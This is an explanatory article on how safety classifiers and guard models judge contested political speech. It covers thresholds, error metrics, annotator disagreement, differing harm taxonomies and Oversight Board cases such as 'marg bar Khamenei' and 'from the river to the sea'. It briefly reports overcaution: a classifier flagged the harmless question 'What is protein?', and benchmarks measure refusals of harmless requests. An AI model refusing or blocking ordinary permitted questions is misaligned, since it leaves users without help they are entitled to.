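# How safety classifiers handle contested political speech and annotator disagreement

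## What safety classifiers do and why political speech is hard for them

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as harmful or acceptable under a set of rules. It takes a single item, such as a social media post, a question typed to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, and returns a verdict, usually with a score between 0 and 1 and often with the name of the rule the item seems to break. Companies use these models because people produce far more material than any staff could read. Facebook and Instagram alone account for hundreds of billions of items a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

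Platform moderation is the older of the two main uses. It began with spam filters and tools that matched copies of known illegal images. EFF, a digital rights organisation, traces the wider use to 2017, when Facebook described using artificial intelligence to remove violent extremist posts. EFF also points to the 2020 pandemic, when platforms suddenly had fewer human moderators and relied on automation instead. The practice continued after that. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since replaced about half of its human review requests with language models, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

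In the newer use, a safety classifier called a guard model screens the prompts and answers of an AI assistant. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, describe the guard as a function, (y, c) = G(S, x). S is the harm taxonomy, a written list of categories with their definitions. The input x is either a user's prompt alone or a prompt together with the assistant's answer. The verdict y is "safe" or "unsafe", and c is the category that an unsafe item violates. If the guard marks a prompt unsafe, the system refuses it. If the guard marks an answer unsafe, the system rejects that answer and the assistant generates another for the guard to check.

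### From a written rule to an action

The *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, concerns a video that an Instagram user posted in the second week of November 2023. The video showed the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City, including injured and lifeless people, some of them children. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tagged human rights groups and news organisations.

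The process starts with a written category. Meta's rule on graphic content banned videos that showed the internal organs of people or dead bodies outside medical settings. It allowed footage of a violent death, but only for adults and behind a warning screen. Under the written rule, whether the video could stay up therefore depended on whether it showed internal organs.

Annotators then produce labelled examples by applying the written rules to sample items. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this stage for OpenAI's text classifier. Its hate category counted threats and derogatory stereotypes as violations, but exempted neutral statements about a group and hateful words quoted in order to comment on them. OpenAI held regular sessions on the cases where annotators and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote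 the instructions. Examples were also hard to find, since only 0.017% of sampled prompts contained hateful threats. So the team picked some items to label at random and used the current version of the model to pick others, choosing some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

Training then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. Most systems train on one verdict per item, though some use the proportion of annotators who chose each verdict. The model learns any pattern that predicts the labels, including unintended ones. Early versions of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team added 69,000 synthetic sentences, some applying insults to groups of people and others applying the same insults to objects, so that the classifier wouldn't rate text as hateful just because it mentioned an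 identity or contained an insult.

The trained model gives each new item a score. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that computes a raw number s for each harm category. The model converts s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), so a raw 0 becomes 0.5 and a raw 2 becomes about 0.88. It then reports every category whose probability reaches 0.5. A high score means the item resembles material that annotators labelled harmful, but it does not measure how bad the item is or how many people would object to it.

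The threshold is the score above which the system treats an item as a violation, and one system can have several. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Other classifiers add a warning screen. Guard models can similarly allow, block, or log an item, or escalate it for further review.

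After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta had lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza. Its system removed the Al-Shifa video. The user appealed, and the system automatically rejected the appeal because the classifier's score was high. No person reviewed the post at either stage, and an appeal that relies on a classifier's score is unlikely to catch a classifier's mistake. After the Board selected the case, Meta concluded that it could not tell whether internal organs were visible. It added that even if they were, the post should have stayed up with a warning because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

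### Counting the errors

A false positive is acceptable content that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is harmful content that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both precision and recall are high. The invented counts below describe one classifier at three thresholds, run on 10,000 posts of which 200 are harmful.

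| Threshold | Harmful and flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 120 | 20 | 60% | 90% | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 140 | 20 | 60 | 88% | 70% | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 105 | 95% | 48% | 0.63 |

With the threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.80, the classifier flags 100 fewer acceptable posts but misses 40 more harmful ones. F1 is highest in the middle row only because it weighs precision and recall equally. A company that fears missed threats more than wrongful removals could reasonably prefer the first row. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 98%. Markov and colleagues dropped accuracy as a check on their annotators for this reason.

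Meta moved the other way in 2025 and raised its thresholds. It also switched off some error-prone systems and in some cases required several layers of review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two in every ten of its enforcement actions in December 2024 may have been mistakes. After these changes, mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. Because the company changed several things at once, the figures do not isolate the effect of the higher thresholds.

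A company's reported error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook in mid-2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was wrong. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter of 2025. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of enforcement actions and the second is a share of everything people posted. Even a rate below 0.1% can allow many mistakes, since 0.1% of 100 billion items would be 100 million.

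All of these measures depend on a reference label, the verdict that the evaluator treats as correct. Suppose a second panel of annotators reviewed the 120 false positives in the table's first row and judged 40 of them harmful. Precision would rise from 60% to 73% without any change to the classifier. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a sample of the company's enforcement actions, and that a third person breaks the tie when two reviewers disagree. A disputed post can therefore count as "truly violating" on a two-to-one vote.

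Guard models have the same problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, gives its smaller model a false positive rate of 4.3% (the share of acceptable prompts that it flags) and a false negative rate of 9.5%, averaged over seven test sets. It argues that most of the apparent misses are labelling mistakes in the test sets. That may well be right, but the company is reviewing its own model's failures and benefits if the labels are at fault.

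### What makes political speech contested

Speech is contested political speech when it is tied to a real political movement or dispute and informed people disagree about whether it is harmful. A bomb threat against a polling station is political but not contested, because hardly anyone disputes that it is harmful. Classification is hard when the same words or pictures serve opposed purposes. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that extremist vocabulary also appears in journalism, historical research and victim support. Attackers may publish footage of a killing as propaganda, and survivors may publish the same footage as evidence. The purpose is often clear only from who posted the item and what they were replying to, so a classifier that receives only the item has little information about its purpose.

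The rules also change with events. The Oversight Board decided the Al-Shifa case together with one about a Facebook video of an Israeli woman on 7 October, begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta's policy that day was to remove third-party footage of the attack in which victims were visible. Around 20 October it began to allow hostage footage, but only from accounts on a special list. From 16 November it extended this to new posts from everyone who shared such footage to condemn, report or raise awareness. The same video could therefore break the rules if posted on 10 October but not on 17 November, and a classifier trained on October's labels would have kept applying the old rule.

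Meta announced in March 2026 that it would remove content about QAnon, a right-wing conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing anti-fascist movement, when it appears together with signs of a threat. Applying this rule requires deciding what counts as a sign of a threat, and supporters and opponents of each movement are unlikely to agree on that.

Users can also see mistakes in moderating political speech as political bias, unlike a misfiled spam message. The user who posted the Al-Shifa video told the Board that the removal was biased against the suffering of Palestinians. Still, people who disagree about politics can agree about moderation. The Board's members differed over Israel's military response and its justification, but all agreed that it was important to protect people's ability to communicate during the crisis.

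### Four reasons annotators disagree

When annotators label the same item differently, a majority vote treats the minority label as noise, but researchers have distinguished several causes of disagreement. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) distinguished sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement over offensive language. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates failures to carry out the task, unclear policy and differing values. Together, the two schemes give four sources of disagreement: careless labelling, ambiguous text, unclear rules and differing values.

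Careless labelling includes misreading the task. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels. Annotators were told to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was fine.

Ambiguous text has more than one valid reading. "Send them back", posted under a news report on a parliament's asylum amendments, could refer to the amendments or to the asylum seekers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question.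 Most of the remaining disagreements came from interpretations that the annotators disagreed with but recognised as valid.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that shows how much unclear rules contribute to annotator disagreement. The researchers split 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.20 in the group that answered from personal feeling, 0.15 in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Detailed rules can evidently remove most of the disagreement, at least on posts like these. High agreement shows only that the annotators applied the same standard,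 and is not evidence that the standard was correct.

People who understand both the text and the rule can still disagree because their values differ. In one of the chatbot conversations, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject. Millennial annotators tended to call that reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues warn against reading such group differences as effects of identity. They also concede that unclear rules and differing values overlap, because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose values it will reflect. Using language models as annotators does not remove disagreement either. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of the replies.

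Only careless labelling is plainly an error, and it can be distinguished from other disagreement by how annotators respond when someone points out the problem. An annotator who rated the user instead of the chatbot will usually change the label after rereading the instructions. Annotators who interpreted "send them back" differently, or who weigh offence against open debate differently, have no such reason to change theirs. If the rule was unclear, an annotator may relabel once the company clarifies it, but the original label broke no rule that existed at the time.

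### Blocking a post and answering a question

A platform classifier acts on text that someone else has already written. The platform can remove the post, leave it up, add a warning or stop recommending it, but none of these actions explains the dispute. An AI assistant asked whether a party's slogan is racist can explain where the slogan came from, what supporters mean by it and why opponents interpret it differently. A good answer to such a question includes the disagreement among informed people.

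If a guard model blocks a prompt, the assistant never gets to answer it. Classifiers can also flag plainly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade of the assistant Claude Fable 5.

Some systems can respond to a classifier's flag with something milder than a refusal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions to the assistant's prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, and stopping the response only in a narrow set of cases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes fast, high-recall classifiers that pick out relevant material in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model that then checks this material against a detailed taxonomy to determine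 how best to respond. With either design, an assistant could respond to a flagged political slogan by giving context instead of refusing. That helps a user who wants to understand the slogan, but it is much less useful for one who wants a leaflet promoting it, because the assistant must then either write the leaflet or decline.

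## How written harm categories draw the line around politics

Whether a guard model flags a request for a party leaflet depends first on the model's harm taxonomy. Under some taxonomies, the political subject alone is enough to flag the request, while under others the leaflet breaks a rule only if it demeans a protected group, encourages a crime or gives voters the wrong polling date.

Three of the best-known taxonomies come from industry. MLCommons, a nonprofit with board members from companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that tests AI assistants' answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the benchmark's 12 hazard categories. Ten of these are intended as a minimum for every country. Users of the standard can leave out the other two, sexual content and specialised advice, the second of which includes advice on voting. Meta's guard model Llama Guard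 4 has 14 categories that largely follow the MLCommons list, and NVIDIA, which hosts the model, publishes their definitions. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers has 13 categories, none of them about politics or elections.

The others come from research and government. *BeaverTails* (2023) is a dataset of questions and answers that annotators sorted into 14 harm categories. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests whether assistants refuse requests in 44 categories. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe *LIONGUARD 2*, a small classifier that the Singapore government runs on its own systems. Its taxonomy was written for Singapore.

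| Taxonomy | Where politics appears | Is party affiliation a protected characteristic? |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Election advice without a disclaimer (optional category) | No. The hate rule expressly lets answers demean people for it |
| Llama Guard 4 | False information about electoral systems and voting | No. It is missing from a closed list |
| OpenAI moderation | No category | No. Attacks on a party's supporters can count as harassment |
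| BeaverTails | "Controversial Topics, Politics" | Unclear. The hate definition ends with "any other defining characteristics" |
| SORRY-Bench | "Political Belief Promotion", with separate categories for extremism and conspiracy theories | The category names do not settle it |
| LionGuard 2 | No category | No. Attacks on a party's supporters count as insults |

A harm taxonomy can define a rule in four basic ways: by topic, protected group, conduct or falsehood. Most taxonomies mix them.

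### Rules by topic

BeaverTails has the plainest topic rule. Its political category covers "controversial topics, political ideologies, or sensitive issues that could lead to disagreement or conflict", which, read literally, includes most of politics. Under the narrower instructions to annotators, an answer is safe if it stays neutral and presents both sides, and unsafe if it gives a strong opinion. In the worked example, it is unsafe to answer a question about Trump supporters by saying that most of them have little education. The instructions also list eating dog meat and comments on the US president or the Chinese government as topics in this category.

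A rule like this also needs a list of settled questions. The BeaverTails instructions exempt some moral issues as "unquestionable", such as whether Hitler was a bad person, and treat the theory that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks as simply wrong. Few people would object to those entries, but somebody has to decide whether topics like the safety of nuclear power or the biology of sex belong on the list, and annotators who get no instruction will decide for themselves.

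Other datasets treat political advocacy itself as a harm. SORRY-Bench places "Political Belief Promotion" in a group of 15 categories that involve no explicit legal violation and are "subject to differing interpretations by model developers and platform policies". *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) describes CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, which include "Political Campaigning", child abuse and malware. Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard also has a political category.

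Such rules have a decent justification, since a company may not want its assistant to campaign for anyone, and a ban on all campaigning is easier to apply evenly than a judgment on each cause. But a decision about what a product should write then becomes a label that marks the text as harmful, and other developers train on that label. The larger release of BeaverTails has 9,233 training items in its political class.

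Those labels do not map well from one taxonomy to another. To compare classifiers on several datasets, Tan and colleagues had to match every category to one of their own six. They counted BeaverTails' political class as "not socially acceptable" misconduct, but found no match for SORRY-Bench's political belief category or Llama Guard's elections category, so neither counted. *CourtGuard* (2026), which judges content against a written policy, reached different verdicts from BeaverTails on some items and partly attributes this to BeaverTails' broad, subjective classes. Ambiguity also contributed, since BeaverTails' annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe only 81.68% of the time.

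A rule based on topic flags partisan text even when it contains no insult, threat or lie, but misses a calm answer that presents two sides of a question when one side is false. It most restricts advocates and people who want help with advocacy. It probably restricts challengers of existing arrangements more than defenders, because a sentence in favour of abolishing a monarchy looks more controversial than one about the king's birthday.

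### Rules by protected group

Llama Guard 4's hate category covers answers that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", which it lists as race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease. OpenAI's list is similar but omits serious disease, and neither list includes political affiliation.

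The sentences "Catholics are parasites who are ruining this country" and "Social Democrats are parasites who are ruining this country" differ only in their target.

AILuminate doesn't allow an assistant to write the first, because it demeans people for their religion, but does allow the second. Under its hate rule, an acceptable answer can demean people on grounds such as "their profession, political affiliation or criminal history". Llama Guard 4 gives the same result because its hate category doesn't list political affiliation.

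OpenAI's definitions cover both sentences, the first as hate and the second as harassment. Harassment includes harassing language "towards any target", and under the definition of hate, hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The difference matters to a developer who blocks hate but only logs harassment. Both categories work on text only, so a meme uploaded as an image with no accompanying text would score 0 in each.

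BeaverTails' hate definition seems to cover both sentences, because a party can be a "defining characteristic" of a group. But its instructions on discrimination list characteristics from age to sexual orientation without mentioning politics, so two careful annotators could disagree by relying on different pages of the same document. Under LionGuard 2, the first sentence is hateful and the second is an insult.

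Small changes of wording can reverse these results. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives longer definitions, which it attributes to Llama Guard 3, that developers can paste into Llama Guard 4's instructions. The longer hate entry has the same closed list but adds that AI models "should not create content that perpetuates negative stereotypes", without specifying which groups the stereotypes must be about. The longer text therefore gives the model a reason to flag the sentence about Social Democrats, which the shorter definition doesn't cover.

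Results from Tan and colleagues suggest that omitting a harm category can greatly affect a classifier's score. On a set of Singaporean texts, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.03 at detecting insults to people outside the protected groups, while OpenAI's model scored 0.51. Llama Guard has no insult category, so the researchers used defamation as the nearest equivalent. Its low score is therefore mostly due to the taxonomy and is a poor measure of the model's skill. The test also covers insults of every kind, not only political ones.

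Training examples can leave the same gap. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the template for the company's synthetic insults to people and objects: "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded". The sentence counted as hateful when the subject was "Latino" and as safe when it was "black blanket". A party's supporters are people but not a demographic group. The written definition puts insults against them under harassment, but those pairs alone would not teach a model how to classify such insults.

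The usual argument against including party affiliation on the list is that people choose their party and can leave it, and that democratic politics depends on freedom to attack parties harshly. The argument is stronger when it is based on power, since parties seek to govern and a governing party could easily exploit a rule that shielded party supporters from contempt. Choice alone is not enough reason to exclude party affiliation, because people also convert and lose their faith, and every list above protects religion.

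Some legal systems protect political belief. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) includes "political belief/association" in its table of legally protected grounds, next to race and religion. An attack on a party can also be an attack on an ethnic group. Turkey's DEM Party draws much of its support from Kurds, so "DEM voters are parasites" may target the party, Kurds or both. An annotator applying AILuminate's rule has to decide which, but can't tell from the sentence alone.

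I expect the right answer to depend on whether a country's party members risk only losing elections or also being fired or killed.

The lists follow local law and custom. Tan and colleagues took race, religion, descent and place of birth from Singapore's constitution, and age, gender, marital status and disability from its employment guidelines. Sexuality appears in neither, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult under their list but as hate under OpenAI's and Meta's. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that they designed OpenAI's taxonomy to fit data drawn largely from a US context.

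Protected-group rules restrict speakers whose politics is about groups, including opponents of immigration, secular critics of religion, and activists who generalise about men or white people. The last group is included because the lists of protected characteristics name sex and race without limiting them to minorities. Much depends on whether a speaker attacks people or ideas. *HateModerate* (2023), which tests classifiers against platform hate rules, has a separate entry for attacks on concepts, institutions and beliefs linked to protected characteristics, which applies only when the attack is likely to contribute to harm such as imminent physical injury. "Islamism is a menace" and "Hindu nationalism is a menace" attack ideas, though some readers will hear an attack on Muslims or Hindus.

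Another entry in *HateModerate* covers calls for political exclusion, which means denying people the right to participate in politics. A call to bar Muslims from voting falls under this rule, but a call to ban a party, such as the campaign in Germany to ban the right-wing AfD, does not, because the rule covers protected groups and a party ban excludes people by political affiliation.

### Rules by conduct

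A conduct rule applies to what a text does. AILuminate's category for violent crimes allows answers that describe such crimes, but not answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. If "someone should shoot them" follows each of the two sentences about parasites, the difference between religion and party no longer matters, because both sentences now encourage murder. OpenAI's model still has a separate category for each, hate/threatening for the religion and harassment/threatening for the party.

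In principle, this is the most even-handed of the four methods. It misses contempt that stops short of a call to act, so most taxonomies add a hate rule. A trained classifier may also fail to learn the distinction. Markov and colleagues give two training examples, a wish to kill all immigrants and a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail. Only the first is hateful, but 17 of the 21 training examples that contained "all immigrants" were labeled hateful, and the model wrongly predicted hate from the phrase alone.

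The wording of conduct rules can still favour one side. AILuminate defines violent crimes as acts of "unlawful violence". A government usually regards its own air strikes as lawful and its opponents' attacks as terrorism, so an annotator who relies on official legal positions will treat praise for the two differently. Meta's definitions also vary in their choice of verb. The longer ones forbid content that "excuses" violent crime, while the shorter ones use "endorse". An essay arguing that apartheid left the African National Congress no alternative to armed struggle arguably excuses sabotage without endorsing it.

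Non-violent lawbreaking raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's illicit category covers advice on "how to commit illicit acts", with shoplifting as the example. This could include advice for climate activists who want to block a road, anti-abortion activists who want to block a clinic entrance, or anyone planning a march in a country that bans marches. BeaverTails goes further by listing "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" under violence, in the same line as arson and street shootings, without requiring the demonstration to be violent or illegal. Conduct rules therefore restrict protest movements and armed oppositions more than people who can pursue their aims through the state.

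### Rules by falsehood

Llama Guard 4's elections category covers "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including when, where and how to vote. AILuminate also covers voting advice, but its test is whether the answer includes a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators not to evaluate the accuracy of such answers.

The two rules can lead to opposite results for the same answer. If an assistant correctly tells a user that the polls close at eight but doesn't advise checking with the electoral office, the answer passes Llama Guard's rule and fails AILuminate's. If it gives the wrong time but includes that advice, the answer fails Llama Guard's rule and passes AILuminate's. Under AILuminate's rule, annotators don't have to research every local election. The advice to check also helps somewhat, though a voter who trusts the wrong time can still miss the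 vote.

Truth is a good standard for claims about polling hours because an authority sets and publishes the hours, but a guard model may not know them. The text that NVIDIA publishes says that elections and defamation can require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these hazards matter a great deal. A classifier that learned last year's rules could flag a correct announcement of this year's.

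Both taxonomies limit defamation to statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. This leaves room for harsh opinions such as "the minister is a disgrace", which can't be verified. A factual claim such as "the minister took a bribe" may be true, false or still before a court.

Falsehood rules miss predictions and misleading selections of true facts. They also depend on what a developer chooses to check. BeaverTails' annotators judged the correctness of facts only where safety, law or morality was at stake. For example, their instructions mark an answer as safe even though it confuses the events of 6 January 2021 with a presidential election in Ukraine. A broader falsehood rule would burden speakers who reject official accounts. These include both conspiracy theorists and whistleblowers, and the public may not yet know which are which when the classifier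 labels their speech.

### Separatism, criticism of the state and election claims

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy of 314 specific risks on sixteen company policies and eight government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China. The political risks fall into four groups: political persuasion, influencing politics, deterring democratic participation and disrupting social order. The last group includes subverting state power and undermining national unity, ideas that come from Chinese regulation.

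These groups have very different effects. A rule against deterring people from voting protects participation in politics, while a rule against undermining national unity limits what participants may argue for. A developer who counts every refusal across the 314 risks as a success credits the model for some refusals that one government demands and many citizens elsewhere would call censorship.

The sentence "Catalonia should become independent", for example, breaks no rule in AILuminate, Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's list. Under BeaverTails, an assistant's response is unsafe if it asserts this as a strong opinion or insists that Catalonia must stay Spanish. A rule against undermining national unity applies only to the separatist claim. Uni-SafeBench, the test set in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), has a politics category for "sensitive geopolitical controversies, national sovereignty,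 or prohibited political propaganda", which could cover either position.

Criticism of the state gets similarly uneven treatment. The keywords for Uni-SafeBench's category include "reactionary speech" and "sensitive leader names", so a complaint about a president may qualify because it names the president. *CARO* (2026), which trains models for content moderation, defines its political category partly as content that "violates political compliance requirements", which has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the requirements. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) includes practices "prohibited by a country's laws" that harm the country's interests or endanger its political landscape, so the same satire could be a violation in one country but lawful in another.

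The terrorism category in BeaverTails-V, as *ProGuard* (2025) reproduces it, covers incitement of violence "or subversive ideologies". A pamphlet advocating non-violent revolution could therefore receive the same label as a bomb threat, and a developer who saw only the label could not tell them apart.

Claims of election fraud are harder to classify because sometimes the fraud is real. Uni-SafeBench lists "election fraud" as a keyword whether or not the claim is true, so an observer's evidence of ballot stuffing falls in the same category as an invented story. Llama Guard 4 requires a factual error, and its wording fits a false claim about how ballots are counted better than a general claim that an election was stolen. A developer still needs a source for deciding which claims are false. After the 2020 presidential election in Belarus, the electoral commission declared a landslide for Alexander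 Lukashenko, and the European Union refused to recognise the result. The developer's choice between those two sources would have determined whether a classifier flagged the government or the opposition.

### Whether narrow definitions settle the dispute

One response is to drop the political categories and keep only narrow rules about conduct. Peaceful separatism, party leaflets and rude remarks about presidents would then no longer count as harmful, whichever side they came from. Annotators would probably also agree more often. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, agreement was far higher with detailed guidelines than with a short definition.

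In AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues instruct annotators to put their own beliefs aside and apply the policy. When a text is truly ambiguous, annotators should lean towards treating it as benign, and when they cannot decide, they should flag it for further review. The policy allows characters in a story to say things that an assistant may not say in conversation, and it allows answers to discuss hateful views to educate.

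Each of those exceptions depends on a judgment about purpose. The same militia leader's speech can be a scene in a novel or a recruitment text with a character's name at the top. *OR-Bench* (2024), which measures how often assistants refuse harmless requests, exempts questions asked purely for knowledge. It also states that nobody can define "illegal" or "unethical" in a way that works for everyone, and covers only common cases.

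Conduct rules are hardest to apply to implied threats. Neither "We know where the election officials live" nor "landlords should remember what happened to the French aristocracy" contains a call to violence. Either could be a threat, a boast or a bad joke, and how readers judge it will depend on recent events and what they already think of the speaker's side. AILuminate favors the benign reading, which protects people who are joking but leaves the official or landlord exposed if the threat is real. Favoring the threatening reading would catch more threats but also remove a lot of ordinary political exaggeration.

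Annotators also disagree about coded language because some know it better than others. An annotator who doesn't know a movement's coded vocabulary sees a harmless phrase, while one who knows it well may see a coded meaning that the speaker didn't intend. A more precise definition of incitement doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the annotators interpret the words differently before they apply the definition.

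## Slogans, symbols and banned organisations

In Farsi, "marg bar Khamenei" literally means "death to Khamenei", but Iranian protesters commonly use it to mean "down with Khamenei". Annotators who have followed the protests see a slogan where those who know only the literal meaning see a threat to kill Iran's Supreme Leader. The Oversight Board has ruled on this phrase and several others that opposing sides interpret differently, and its decisions describe in unusual detail how Meta applied general rules about threats, hate and terrorism to real movements.

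### "Death to Khamenei"

The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) concerns a cartoon that a Facebook user posted in July 2022. The cartoon showed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei with his beard forming a fist around a blindfolded, chained woman in a hijab. The caption directed "marg bar" at the "anti-women Islamic government" and its "filthy leader Khamenei". A moderator removed the post as a threat. Meta also stopped the user from creating any content for seven days and from posting in groups for 30 days. This happened just before an official celebration of compulsory hijab, which critics use to protest.

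The moderator had followed instructions. Meta generally allows people to write "death to" someone because, in its view, the word "death" does not name a method of violence. Its unpublished guidance made an exception for "high-risk" people, a confidential list of categories that included heads of state, election candidates, journalists and activists. If the target fell into one of these categories, moderators had to remove the post regardless of context. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives powerful rulers the same protection as vulnerable journalists.

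After the Board took the case, Meta restored the post as newsworthy, while maintaining that it broke the rule. By then the day of protest had passed and the author had served both penalties. The Board found, with no recorded dissent, that the post had never broken the rule, since the slogan was not a credible threat in that context. But it refused to approve "death to" in general. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be much more dangerous, because the novelist is the subject of a fatwa and someone had recently tried to kill him. Meta would also have to remove calls for the death of politicians during something like the Washington riot of 6 January 2021, because the politicians were in danger and English speakers rarely use the phrase as rhetoric.

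From 23 January 2023 Meta allowed the slogan in the context of the Iranian protests and began reversing earlier penalties, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* reports that the Board later counted about 30% more Instagram posts containing the slogan than before its decision, but found no significant change on Facebook. A before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of the new rule from a change in how often people used the slogan.

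### "From the river to the sea"

"From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean, which today comprises Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. Palestinian protesters used the phrase long before Hamas existed. Hamas adopted it in its 2017 charter, and the 1977 platform of Israel's Likud party used similar language, saying there would be only Israeli sovereignty between the sea and the Jordan. People who use the phrase may want equal rights in a single state, two states, a ceasefire or the destruction of Israel. Many Jewish people hear it as a call to expel or kill them.

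The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) covers three Facebook items from November 2023. One was a comment that used the phrase as a hashtag, alongside "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Another was an image of watermelon slices spelling out the phrase, which had about 8 million views and drew reports from 937 users. The third was a statement by a Canadian community organisation that condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers" and declared solidarity with Palestinian Muslims, Christians and anti-Zionist Jews. Meta left all three up, and users who had reported them appealed.

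Meta had concluded that the phrase alone broke none of its rules on hate speech, incitement and dangerous organisations. Every member of the Board agreed that the three items should stay up, but members disagreed about what Meta should do with a post that contains the phrase and gives no other clue to its meaning.

The majority opposed banning the phrase, removing it by default, or even using it to trigger review. Meta could still remove a post for other elements, such as "go back to Poland" or a picture of a paraglider, which recalls how some of the attackers entered Israel on 7 October 2023. A minority thought the attack had changed what the phrase conveys, so Meta should presume that it glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly signals otherwise. The two sides disagreed about which risk Meta should accept when a post is ambiguous, removing a protester's post or showing a Jewish user what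 may be an endorsement of a massacre.

Usage data support the majority's view, but less strongly than they first appear to. The Board's researchers found that English posts containing the phrase on Facebook rose from about 1,400 in the six months before the attack to 82,082 in the six months after. They found none that explicitly called for the death of Jewish people or supported the attack. However, their data excluded content Meta had already removed, which is where such posts would be. Meta's staff checked hashtags containing the phrase and found only a handful of violations, all for reasons other than the phrase.

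Governments and courts also disagree about the phrase. Germany's interior ministry designated it a Hamas slogan, and Meta restricted access to some posts there at the authorities' request. A court in Münster held that the phrase alone could not count as incitement, while a higher court in another state left a prohibition in place. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted 377 to 44 to condemn the phrase as antisemitic. Annotators told to follow official positions would therefore have to label the phrase differently depending on the country, and in Germany perhaps depending on the court.

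### "Shaheed"

The Arabic word "shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for accident victims, soldiers and civilians who die in air strikes, and it is a common name. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The word probably caused more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word or phrase, according to the Oversight Board's March 2024 advisory opinion *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, which Meta had requested.

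Meta normally lets people report on, neutrally discuss or condemn a listed person, but it did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed". The Board gave the example of a road named after a listed person with the title "shaheed". Meta would remove a resident's complaint about the road's condition if the post used the road's full name. In another of the Board's examples, Meta would remove a human rights defender's post for using the word while condemning the state's summary execution of a listed person.

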